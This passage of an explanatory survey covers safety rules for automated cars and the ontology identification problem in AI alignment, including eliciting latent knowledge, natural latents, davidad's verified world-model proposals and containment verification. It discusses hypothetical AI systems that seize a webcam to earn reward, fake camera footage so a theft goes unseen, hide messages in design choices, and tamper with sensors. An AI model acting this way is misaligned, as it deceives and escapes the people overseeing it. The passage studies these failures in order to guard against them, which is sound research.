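The vocabularies above describe situations but do not specify how a car should behave in them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the car technology company Mobileye, proposed such rules under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The best-known one gives the minimum distance between a car and the one in front:

*d* = max{0, *v*_r ρ + ½ *a*_accel ρ² + (*v*_r + ρ *a*_accel)² / (2 *b*_min) − *v*_f² / (2 *b*_max)}

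The rule covers a case in which the front car suddenly brakes while the rear car, at worst, accelerates until it responds. It uses these variables:

- *v*_r and *v*_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- ρ, the rear car's response time;
- *a*_accel, the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time;
- *b*_min, the least braking that the rear car will then apply;
- *b*_max, the hardest braking that the front car is assumed to apply.

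Suppose both cars travel at 14 metres a second, ρ is 0.5 seconds, and *a*_accel, *b*_min and *b*_max are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The distance is then 7 + 0.25 + 28.125 − 12.25, or about 23.1 metres.

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in about 2.5 metres less, and the rear car hits it at about 4.4 metres a second. The proof that a car following the rule never hits the one in front is still valid, but its assumption about *b*_max was false. Assuming a larger *b*_max makes such failures rarer but requires more cautious driving. If *b*_max is infinite, a car must treat the one in front as if it were standing still, and the required following distance in this example rises to 35.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to choose the values.

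*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rules for cars driving in the same direction or towards each other. It treats the two situations separately and assumes that a car must stop completely and change gear before switching between them.

RSS is meant to ensure that the automated car never *causes* an accident, which is a weaker goal than preventing injury. If a pedestrian waits at a red light, the car may assume that she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out when the car is already too close to stop, the car can hit her without violating the rules. But if she enters the road at a safe distance, the car must brake even though it has priority.

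The rules for pedestrians also need numbers. For a person standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of half a second and an acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared, which gives a zone of 50 centimetres around the person. They say the same values give a zone about 15 metres long for a pedestrian running at 10 km/h. With these values, the formula for the rear car's stopping distance gives only about 5 metres, and their explanation does not account for the difference.

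In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published the standard IEEE 2846 to make such assumptions explicit. It sets out the minimum assumptions that developers of safety models must consider about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. One example in IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) is whether a driver should expect a pedestrian to jump sideways into the road at any moment. In a report on the draft, IEEE (2021) lists speed, heading, rate of turning, braking capability and response time among the properties to consider.

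In the following-distance formula, *b*_max is the main assumption about another road user's behaviour. The manufacturer can measure ρ and *b*_min on its own car, but cannot know how hard an unfamiliar car ahead will brake. A companion document, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes ways to choose and validate such values in a given scenario. IEEE has also approved an amendment to the main standard, 2846a-2025.

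### Two accidents

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her several seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it failed to recognise that she was steadily crossing the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

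The Board named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety management. The categories also contributed, because the software's prediction depended on the label. A system could instead keep an object's track when its label changes, and assume an unidentified object may move into the road.

A shared vocabulary might not have supplied the right label. In the ontology of Westhofen and colleagues, a bicyclist is a human "mounted" on a bicycle, where "mounted" means touching another object physically and stably. Somebody pushing a bicycle with both hands might meet that definition. The ontology is clearly meant to separate riders from people on foot, since its rule about pedestrian crossings depends on that distinction, but the wording does not guarantee it.

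In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath. Cruise commissioned an inquiry from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. They found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which led it to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

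Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor collisions because it clears the road. Here it was dangerous because somebody was trapped under the car, which the car's software had not established. Engineers could write "always (if a person is under the car then the car does not move)", but they can express this in a model only if its variables distinguish a trapped person from an empty road. Even then, the car needs a way to detect the person, or a rule that it stays still after any collision until somebody has checked.

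Neither accident required a broken component, so both involved the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 addresses, but they had different remedies. In Tempe, the software had a "pedestrian" category but did not apply it to the person in front of the car, and its rule for how pedestrians behave was too narrow. In San Francisco, the software needed to distinguish collisions that leave somebody under the car from those that do not.

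### Comparable evidence and its limits

Shared terms are most useful when evidence comes from several sources. Westhofen and colleagues point out that if a manufacturer argues its software misses few enough pedestrians to be safe, "pedestrian" must mean the same thing in the rest of the safety argument as it did to the people who labelled the test data. A common ontology lets a computer check some of this consistency, and lets engineers combine drone recordings, test drives and simulations. The layers also make descriptions reusable, since one description of a junction in Layers 1 and 2 can serve for every recording made there.

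Regulators increasingly rely on such arguments. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must provide a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, and run a safety management system. The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation. The latter requires virtual, track and road tests, and monitoring after vehicles enter service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

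Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft technical regulation took about ten years and does not set a single performance threshold. Manufacturers can therefore adapt their arguments to different vehicles, but two safety cases may count hazards differently. An authority that wants to compare them needs the definitions and measurements behind the counts.

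The main objection to shared ontologies is that cars keep encountering things that nobody has listed. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of a person in a carnival costume whose shape the car does not recognise. Their logic helps guard against this with the *open-world assumption*, which means the software does not conclude that the road is empty just because it cannot prove that a person is present. But the car still has to decide what to do, and if it assumes a person may be present wherever it cannot prove otherwise, it may hardly move.

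Developers want to show that their tests cover every relevant scenario. Ontology software can check whether a list of scenario classes is logically complete. For example, it can detect that a list containing only left turns and right turns leaves out cars that drive straight on. But this check only covers situations that the vocabulary can describe, and Westhofen and colleagues did not evaluate it in practice.

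The argument that the vocabulary will become complete assumes that there are finitely many criticality phenomena and that each leaves recognisable traces in data. If so, unexplained dangerous situations should become rarer as engineers add phenomena to the vocabulary. This is a reasonable way to find common hazards, but it gives weak evidence about rare ones. If a hazard occurs on average once in a million hours of driving, there is about a 37 per cent chance that a million hours of recordings will contain no example of it.

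Counts of listed hazards can also exaggerate coverage. In the earlier example, the parked van was dangerous only in combination with a pedestrian, a speed and a short sightline. A catalogue of 300 phenomena has 44,850 possible pairs and about 4.5 million possible groups of three. Some of these cannot occur, but a developer who has tested each phenomenon once has tested very few of the rest.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the related objection that a developer may tune the car to pass the scenarios listed in a scenario-based test, so success on those is weak evidence about similar ones. Their alternative avoids listing every scenario but relies on assumptions about how other people drive. Testing by mileage alone is even less practical. They calculate that showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and that a change to the driving software would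 require starting again.

Standards change slowly because many organisations have to agree on them, while a new kind of scooter can spread through a city in a single summer. Developers can add local terms in the meantime, but this makes their results harder to compare. The same problem applies to the UN rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists system updates, thresholds and the practical details of in-service monitoring among the subjects for later work. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

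Companies that agree on a term may still measure it differently. One may report "strong braking" above 4.61 metres per second squared and another above 4, so in the Aachen recording they could have disagreed about whether the same car had braked strongly. Publishing the thresholds makes such differences visible, and keeping the measured deceleration as well as the label lets others recount the events under their own definition.

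## The ontology identification problem

People wrote the vocabularies for automated driving, so an engineer can look up what "pedestrian" means. A world model that an AI system has learned from data has no such definitions, and it may predict accurately using internal quantities that nobody chose or named. The *ontology identification problem* is to find what in such a model corresponds to the things people care about. Until engineers solve it for a particular model, they cannot write a specification in that model's variables, because they do not know which variables, if any, stand for a worker or a gas.

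### A machine that makes diamond

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an explanatory article on AI alignment, imagines an agent whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems easy to define, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. It also avoids disputes about human values. Two difficulties remain:

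- *Unknown substrate.* The designers may not know what the world is ultimately made of. They can define carbon by its six protons and protons by their quarks, but physicists may yet discover something beneath quarks.
- *Unknown representation.* The designers may know exactly what diamond is and still be unable to find it in the agent's model.

AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, illustrates unknown representation. Its hypotheses about the world are computer programs that predict its sensory input. If that input comes from a webcam, people can understand a program's output because it has the same format as the webcam's data. But they have no general rule for interpreting the rest of the program, even if it contains a model of every atom in the world. The designers could reward the agent for pictures of diamonds rather than for diamonds themselves, but it could earn that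 reward by taking over the webcam.

Arbital then removes this difficulty by restricting the agent to hypotheses in a fixed format. Each hypothesis is a simulated universe of atoms without nuclei, in which the number 6 marks a carbon atom and every atom has a list of the atoms bonded to it. Counting diamond is now simple, but the real world contains nuclei, which the agent cannot represent. After the agent sees the results of nuclear experiments, its simplest remaining hypothesis is that a gigantic computer, built from atoms without nuclei, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the webcam. The agent would then try to make diamond in the imaginary universe outside that computer, and it is not obvious what it would do in the real one.

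A person would redefine carbon as a nucleus with six protons. Arbital offers no formula that would make an agent do the same, although de Blanc's translation method attempts something similar for small models. A formula might also have to settle questions of value, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the old definition does not determine whether it qualifies. The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in its new model, and its definition of "programmer" might mention carbon atoms too.

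The problem can arise even if the agent discovers no new physics. A practical agent would represent an aeroplane by its wings in one calculation and by its atoms in another. According to Arbital, such an agent can be expected to find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovers what lies beneath quarks.

### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, focuses on unknown representation. In its example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People can watch the room through a camera, but the system's plans are too complicated for them to follow.

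The system contains a *predictor*, a learned model that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure then picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. One such sequence might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a false image of it. To predict that image correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The report calls this kind of information *latent knowledge*.

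Developers could try to extract this knowledge by training a *reporter*, an additional component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Two very different reporters would get every one of these cases right:

- The *direct translator* finds what in the predictor corresponds to the diamond's location and answers from that. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, for example, the translator checks the points inside the room.
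- The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on its pedestal | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a false image | "No" | "Yes" | No |

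The reporters differ only in the last case, for which the developers have no reliable labels. Both have the same error on the training data, so minimizing that error does not favor the translator. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes. If training produced the human simulator, a specification that required the reporter always to answer "yes" would hold throughout the theft.

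Christiano and colleagues test each possible remedy by looking for any conceivable case in which it fails. One remedy is to get labels from somebody who knows more than the observers. A person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software flaws, and the operator exploits number 9 while the observers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the observers then gives the wrong answer, and training penalises it.

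The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter matches the operator's labels as well as the translator does, but it still fails if the vault's AI system exploits a property of transistors that no human understands. AI assistants could teach the operator more science, but training a predictor may produce such knowledge with much less computation than explaining it to people would take.

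Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters. The translator might be simpler than the human simulator, because it needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, and the size of the human simulator does not depend on the predictor, so the human simulator could be the simpler of the two if the predictor is large enough. For example, if the predictor describes the room by molecules, then by atoms and then by fields, each layer may lengthen the definition of "diamond".

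Christiano and colleagues think penalising the reporter's computing time is somewhat more promising, because a translator can reuse calculations that the predictor has already made. They could not rule out that a cleverly chosen data set would make the penalty work.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers a later suggestion to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator can earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. When the video is consistent with several stories, the simulator picks one at random, so its answers vary more without being more truthful.

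These counterexamples show only that each remedy could fail. In an ordinary neural network, simple training might still produce a translator. But a guarantee has to rule out the human simulator, and none of these remedies does. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

### An argument against automatic identification

A more general argument starts by supposing that somebody has an automatic method for producing trustworthy reporters, and then derives an implausible result. It considers one yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and has four premises:

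1. *Narrow data.* The method uses a finite number of labelled examples, all from an "easy set" of cases that people can recognise as easy and judge perfectly.
2. *Safety.* The resulting reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
3. *Generalisation.* The reporter correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set, provided that the predictor's calculations contain what it needs.
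4. *Suitable predictors.* As long as such cases remain, developers can train a predictor whose calculations contain what the next reporter needs.

Every new "yes" is correct by the safety premise, so developers can add those cases to the easy set and repeat the process with a new predictor and reporter. They keep all the reporters and answer "yes" whenever any of them does. This combination is also safe, because no reporter ever gives a false "yes". The process reaches a *fixed point*, where another round changes nothing, only when the easy set contains every "yes" case. The combination then answers every case correctly.

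A few easy examples would therefore have settled the question for every possible case, including ones that would make people reconsider their concepts. Suppose a surgical robot has turned a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules, and the question is whether the dog is healthy. Every organ works, but the dog will starve because it cannot digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. To treat the two cases differently, a reporter seems to need information about what people value in dogs and diamonds, which the easy examples did not contain. The conclusion is that no automatic method can satisfy all the premises.

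The fourth premise is probably the weakest, because it assumes that the necessary information can always be found in some predictor, which is close to assuming the surprising conclusion. The generalisation premise is also weaker than it looks, because a process can keep adding new cases forever without covering them all. For example, a program that sorts essays by topic could learn, in each round, to ignore one more blank space at the end. It would handle more essays after every round but never learn to handle a harder one.

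The safety premise requires certainty, which no method trained on data is likely to provide. With a weaker guarantee, errors accumulate over rounds. If each of 1,000 rounds independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of adding only correct labels, the chance that all labels are correct is about 37 per cent. Developers could require several reporters with different sensors to agree, but this helps little if the reporters make the same mistakes.

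Repeated training on the method's own answers also adds no information, so if the easy examples are compatible with two different answers to a hard case, more rounds cannot reveal which is right. Defenders of the argument can reply that nobody knows how much the original examples imply, and that the extra rounds may just be working out those implications.

The argument also assumes that every case has a true answer of "yes" or "no". If a machine takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it, there may be no fact about whether it is the same diamond. A reporter could answer "unclear" in such cases, and a planner could restrict itself to plans with a clear "yes". Expansion would then stop at the edge of the clear cases, and the implausible result would not follow. However, the reporter must recognise which cases are unclear, and somebody who has never heard of mirror-image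 molecules would call the dog's case clear.

The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust any method that promises correct answers everywhere. It does not rule out that people could identify concepts by studying a particular model, or that a method could apply those concepts to moderately different situations and abstain beyond them.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth proposed a more hopeful view, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review, summarises it as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. An abstraction here is a short summary that keeps the information useful for prediction, such as the temperature of a gas instead of the movements of its molecules. If the hypothesis holds for the concepts of diamonds and people, a learned model probably contains something close to those concepts, and the direct translator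 may be fairly simple.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one model's concept must have a translation in another. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each model also has a *latent variable*, which its owner does not observe directly but uses to explain the observations. Call these variables Λ_A and Λ_B. The theorem uses three conditions:

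- *Agreement*: both models give the same probabilities to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂.
- *Mediation*: each latent variable accounts for the whole connection between the two parts, so that P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to determine Alice's variable, so that *H*(Λ_A | *X*₁) = *H*(Λ_A | *X*₂) = 0.

A variable that satisfies both the mediation and redundancy conditions is a *natural latent*. Given agreement and mediation, Alice can be sure that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if Λ_A also satisfies redundancy.

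The proof starts from redundancy, which means Alice can calculate Λ_A from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ and always get the same result. Once Λ_B is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so the two calculations are independent too. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant, so Λ_B must determine Λ_A. Conversely, Bob can use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent variable, since either one trivially satisfies mediation. If Λ_A is a function of every latent variable he could use, it must be a function of *X*₁ alone and of *X*₂ alone, which is redundancy.

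Temperature is a natural latent for a gas in equilibrium. Any moderately large portion of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one portion provide almost no information about those in a distant one. Any model that explains the connection between the portions must therefore contain the temperature in some form.

The theorem also covers approximate cases. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same for a second batch of 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is almost fair, both batches will have the same majority. If every bias is equally likely at the start, someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12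 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

The theorem would let engineers check some terms in a safety specification in advance. If a term stands for a natural latent, every learned model that meets the theorem's conditions contains a translation of it, including models that nobody has trained yet. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the same test to find concepts that will survive a change of theory.

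The guarantee applies only when natural latents exist, and a given pair of observations may not have any, even approximate ones. The theorem also shows that a translation exists but doesn't provide it, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Developers who look for the translation by training a reporter on easy cases may therefore still get the human simulator.

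The redundancy condition is especially hard to satisfy for hidden harms. Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are videos from two cameras. If a thief can falsify one video, it no longer determines whether the diamond is in the room. Engineers could instead let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the complete physical state of the room at noon and one minute later. Each state would then determine the diamond's location, but the agreement condition would require people and the AI system to make the same predictions about details that people never observe.

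The theory is also still changing. An earlier definition allowed *stochastic* natural latents, whose values the observations need not determine exactly. Suppose the air temperature determines both whether a mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples, and both change at the same threshold. Someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature by checking for goose pimples, but still does not know the exact temperature. A *deterministic* natural latent would record only whether the temperature is above or below the threshold.

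In 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof that whenever an approximate latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind exists too, but a step in the proof turned out to be invalid. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, from January 2026, reports cases in which the error in a step of this kind has no upper limit, although its authors still expected the claim to be true. A new proof appeared in August 2026. The 2025 translation theorem uses the stricter definition, so it does not depend on this result.

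Whether real systems converge on the same concepts is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell point out that children learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out the likely meanings. They also cite evidence that different neural networks develop similar internal representations. But these networks learn largely from photographs, text and code that people produced, so the similarity may come from the shared data. The similarity is therefore weaker evidence that the same concepts would develop in a system that learns mostly from its own experiments or from instruments unlike human senses.

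### Human concepts in learned models

Language models offer a direct way to look for human concepts. *Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for categories in BERT and ELMo, two early language models, without specifying them in advance. The paper trained a classifier on yes-or-no labels, but made it choose each answer by first assigning the input to a subcategory. The classifier had to form these subcategories itself from the language model's internal representations. The paper then compared them with the categories linguists use.

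The subcategories were stable and consistent. Some matched familiar concepts, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others departed from the standard categories, for example by separating large numbers from small ones. This supports a moderate version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which learned and human concepts overlap but are not identical. The categories concern words and their roles in sentences, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model of the physical world would contain concepts such as "injury" or "occupied".

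Similar predictions do not guarantee similar concepts either. Tests by Ji and colleagues showed that a model can predict accurately with the wrong number of hidden states. Even if the number is right, the states may stand for the wrong things.

Engineers can also find a concept in a model without being able to detect it reliably. They often use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect a concept from a network's internal activity. Suppose that the workshop's world model is a neural network, and that a probe detects carbon monoxide in it with 99 per cent accuracy. If every leak in the labelled data came from the heater, the probe may have learned to detect an overheated heater instead. It would then miss carbon monoxide from a petrol engine running indoors while the heater is off. High accuracy was similarly misleading in Kim and colleagues' robot experiments.

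Engineers can test the probe on gas from other sources, and on an overheated heater that does not leak. They can also change the internal quantity that the probe reads and check whether the network's predictions change as they would if the gas had changed. If the predicted gas readings stay the same, the probe has probably found something that only correlates with the gas. If they change, the quantity might still represent the sensor's display and not the air, just as the vault's predictor can represent the video separately from the diamond. To tell whether it represents the display or the air, engineers need cases where the sensor is wrong and they know the true concentration from another source.

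## Whether human-written world models avoid ontology identification

The engineers in the workshop never had to search a neural network for carbon monoxide, because they wrote the world model themselves and chose *c* to stand for the gas. This suggests a way to avoid the ontology identification problem. The argument has three premises:

1. People choose the world model's variables, so they know what each one stands for.
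2. The safety specification uses only those variables.
3. The verifier reads only the world model, the specification and the AI system's output.

It follows that nobody needs to interpret the AI system's own concepts to check that its output is safe.

Suppose an AI system proposes a plan for the vent each morning, when the air is clean. One plan shuts the vent for three minutes and then leaves it open. At the largest leak the gas reaches 30 ppm and rises no further, so the verifier accepts the plan. The verifier rejects another plan that shuts the vent for ten minutes, because the gas could reach 100 ppm. The system may have worked out both plans using quantities that no human has named, but this doesn't affect the result, because the verifier calculates the gas level itself. In the vault example, people had to find the diamond in the predictor's calculations.

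### What the proposal's authors claim

David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed an early form of this approach in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). His proposal separates learning about the world and people's wishes from planning, and planning from acting in real time. AI services would write parts of a formal world model, and people would review those parts much as programmers review code.

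The design depends on what Davidad calls the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. It holds that a model can predict enough of the world, accurately enough, to end the period of greatest danger from AI, and that some group of people can understand the whole model as well as people understand existing science. He finds this much more plausible than extracting latent knowledge from an AI system trained as a single unit.

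He accepts that AI systems may learn things that people cannot understand. He plans to discard those things and use the rest, which he expects to work for world models but not for policies. The rules of Go are short, for example, but the best way to play is beyond human understanding. He also notes that his plan and the search for latent knowledge share some research topics, including the gaps between human and machine-learned ontologies.

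Davidad's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023) covers thirteen problems, but not ontology identification. He hopes that people can check the ontology and the specification instead of the AI system's plans, because scientific principles are much simpler than engineering designs. He concedes that even the absence of a catastrophe is hard to specify, mainly because it is hard to connect high-level human concepts to the physical mechanisms that an AI system can affect.

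Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) also say that a verifier can provide a guarantee even if the AI system remains uninterpretable. They consider it an empirical question for each domain whether an interpretable world model is easier to create than an interpretable policy.

These texts propose human-readable models as a place to work on the problem of matching concepts to the world. None of them claims that human-written models remove that problem, so the three-premise argument claims more than any of them does.

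### Writing and auditing the model

People can easily choose three variables for a workshop, but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to model human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems accurately enough by hand.

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which davidad proofread, describes a world model that would cover everything from quantum chemistry upwards. AI systems would extract scientific knowledge from about 2 million papers, and people would check the resulting model line by line. Davidad thought the project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. One commenter found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be that easy to make. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, davidad said that checking the model could involve hundreds of thousands of scientists, with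 help from AI.

He has compared the task to reviewing Google's code, where he says at least three people have checked each of several billion lines. Reviewers can find a wrong line, but they are less likely to notice a missing variable, because it has no line to check.

Davidad's main reply to worries about the model's size is that it only has to support proofs of particular claims, not simulate the world. One such claim is that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent. Where scientists are unsure, the model can include a range of possibilities. If the range is too wide, the verifier approves nothing, which he regards as a failed project but not a catastrophe.

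This reply works only for variables that the model contains. The workshop model has no variable for solvent fumes, so the verifier can still approve a plan that poisons people with them.

Human categories may therefore omit what matters, even in a model that people fully understand. Davidad responds by looking for simple conditions that rule out the worst outcomes. In an example that Kolly and Segerie report, someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. The condition works because engineers know how sound damages the ear. It offers no protection against a drug that damages hearing, so someone still has to list the ways a harm can occur.

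A comment on davidad's 2023 list gives a harder example: AI systems might spread propaganda so effective that people virtually go insane. A specification that forbids this would have to distinguish manipulation from a good argument, and the commenter doubted that anyone could write such a rule without first working out what human values are.

Davidad replied that his design makes manipulation unattractive to the planner without defining it. The world model would leave human behaviour largely unspecified, so the planner could not calculate how people would respond to a message. The planner would also be penalised for making the world differ from how it would have developed without powerful AI. The commenter asked how to measure such changes, since any useful action has countless side effects. A model that does not specify how people react to language also cannot represent manipulation as a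 harm, so the protection depends on measuring these changes correctly. Davidad also acknowledged that someone could deliberately add a detailed model of how the brain responds to language, which he classed as misuse.

### From sensor readings to model states

A deployed system must determine which model state it is in using only sensor readings. The plans for the vent, for example, assumed that the morning air was clean, and somebody had to establish that it was. In the Open Agency Architecture, a large group of "state estimators" infers the state, and the system combines their results.

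If the readings are camera images, each estimator will probably be a neural network. The engineers then have to find out whether what the network classifies as "occupied" matches what they mean by the word. This is the difficulty with learned predicates described earlier, and a small case of ontology identification. It is easier than the vault example because a person can usually walk into the room and check.

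Using many estimators helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three networks misses a person in one minute out of a hundred. If their errors are independent, all three miss the person in one minute out of a million. But if they all fail whenever the room is dark, all three can miss the person in the same one minute out of a hundred.

An AI system might also cause such errors by interfering with the sensors. Davidad argues that the proof already rules this out, because the verifier checks plans against the entire world model. But the proof rules out only interference that the model represents. If the model includes the lights and their effect on the cameras, the verifier can reject a plan that dims the lights while somebody is in the room. Otherwise the plan appears harmless.

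### From outputs to effects

Verification also requires a description of what an output does. This is simple for a command to a vent motor, but an AI system may also produce advice in English, a computer program or a DNA sequence. Davidad would draw a fixed boundary between the system and the world and write *bridge rules*, which connect the system's inputs and outputs to the model. The workshop's AI system might send the owner a message recommending that the wall grilles be bricked up. If the bridge rules cover only the vent motor, that message has no effect in the model.

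An output can also carry information that the bridge rules ignore. Suppose 1,024 designs for a protective mask satisfy the specification equally well. The AI system can send a hidden 10-bit message by choosing one of them. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, davidad proposes removing this freedom by ranking perhaps 50 criteria, such as cost, weight and smoothness, and using each to break ties left by the previous ones. The system would have to prove that exactly one design is best, so it could still withhold the answer but could not choose among several.

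He estimates that tasks with such specifications generate 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. Requiring a unique answer leaves no room for hidden messages, but the answer can still be harmful. For example, the best mask by all 50 criteria might still give people a rash if none of the criteria concerns skin.

### Between hand-written and learned models

Several proposals aim for models that are larger than people could write but easier to read than an ordinary neural network. In each, someone still has to match the model's terms to things in the world.

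**Models written by AI and audited by people.** Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs. Because language models learn from human-written code, these programs might be readable by default. Dalrymple and colleagues expect accuracy to be one of the main challenges.

The matching problem reappears in the variables' names. A language model could write a variable called "occupied" that, like the door system described earlier, records only badge scans. An auditor who trusts the name will approve it, and auditors of a very large program have to trust many names. The Open Agency Architecture includes AI services that search for trajectories the world model allows but people would find surprising, and for trajectories that satisfy the specification but people would dislike. These searches could expose many mistakes, but they could not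 show a visitor entering without a badge unless the model represented people's locations separately from badge scans.

**Scientist AI.** In 2025, Yoshua Bengio (a co-author of the 2024 paper) and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses them to answer questions. Both represent uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an earlier form of the idea, in which a neural network estimates the probability of each theory given the data. To keep the theories readable, developers could favour those that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error.

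A successful round trip shows that the wording was preserved, but not that it refers to the right thing. The sentence "the room is occupied" could come back unchanged even if the system counted only people who are standing up.

Keeping many theories has one advantage over training a single reporter. In the vault, the same data fit both "the diamond is in the room" and "an observer would think that the diamond is in the room". A system that gives weight to both readings can warn people when the two disagree. But such systems usually give simpler theories more weight at first. If the correct reading takes 20 more bits to describe, it might start with about a millionth of the other's probability, and a planner that ignores very unlikely theories would then ignore the correct one.

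**Standalone world models.** *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes producing a complete world model in a symbolic language without building an agent around it. An algorithm would compress a large, varied dataset into the shortest possible description, measuring length in a language people know, such as Python.

The proposal addresses changes of ontology by letting the algorithm use unfamiliar concepts if they describe the world better than ours. The algorithm must first define these concepts, and each definition makes the description longer. The proposal predicts that the shortest definitions will build on one another in small steps that people can follow. A neural network would be a long definition because the description would have to list every parameter. The result would still be hard to read, like a vast program that has to be understood while learning new physics from a textbook.

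This depends on the world having a layered structure that people can follow. If the shortest description of human faces requires a million separate numbers, the algorithm will include them, and that part of the model will be as opaque as a neural network.

Matching terms to data is also an open problem within the agenda, under the name "truesight". The same pixel in a camera image may show a worker in one frame and a wall in the next, so the algorithm has to recognise a worker wherever one appears. The agenda has no formal statement of this problem yet. Learning a concept also takes many examples of it, but finding those examples requires already knowing the concept. The agenda contains only preliminary ideas for resolving this circularity.

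One commenter objected that an accurate model of the world must include models of the people in it, and that a simulated agent might try to influence the model's users. The author first suggests leaving agents out of the data, for example by modelling only physics and biology. Such a model might help with medical research, but it would be little use for a specification that depends on when workers enter a room.

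### Containment verification

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, avoid relying on the AI system's concepts more completely than any of these proposals. They verify an *agentic framework*, the ordinary software that carries out the actions an AI model requests. Their proof represents the AI model as an empty procedure that may return any action of the permitted types, so the result holds for every AI model, however capable or hostile.

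The safety policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′), where *s* and *s*′ are the states before and after a step, *a* is the requested action and *e* is the event that the software produces. If the software rejects an action, *e* is an event with no outside effect. The main theorem has two assumptions:

- A simple model of the software satisfies its policy for every possible sequence of actions.
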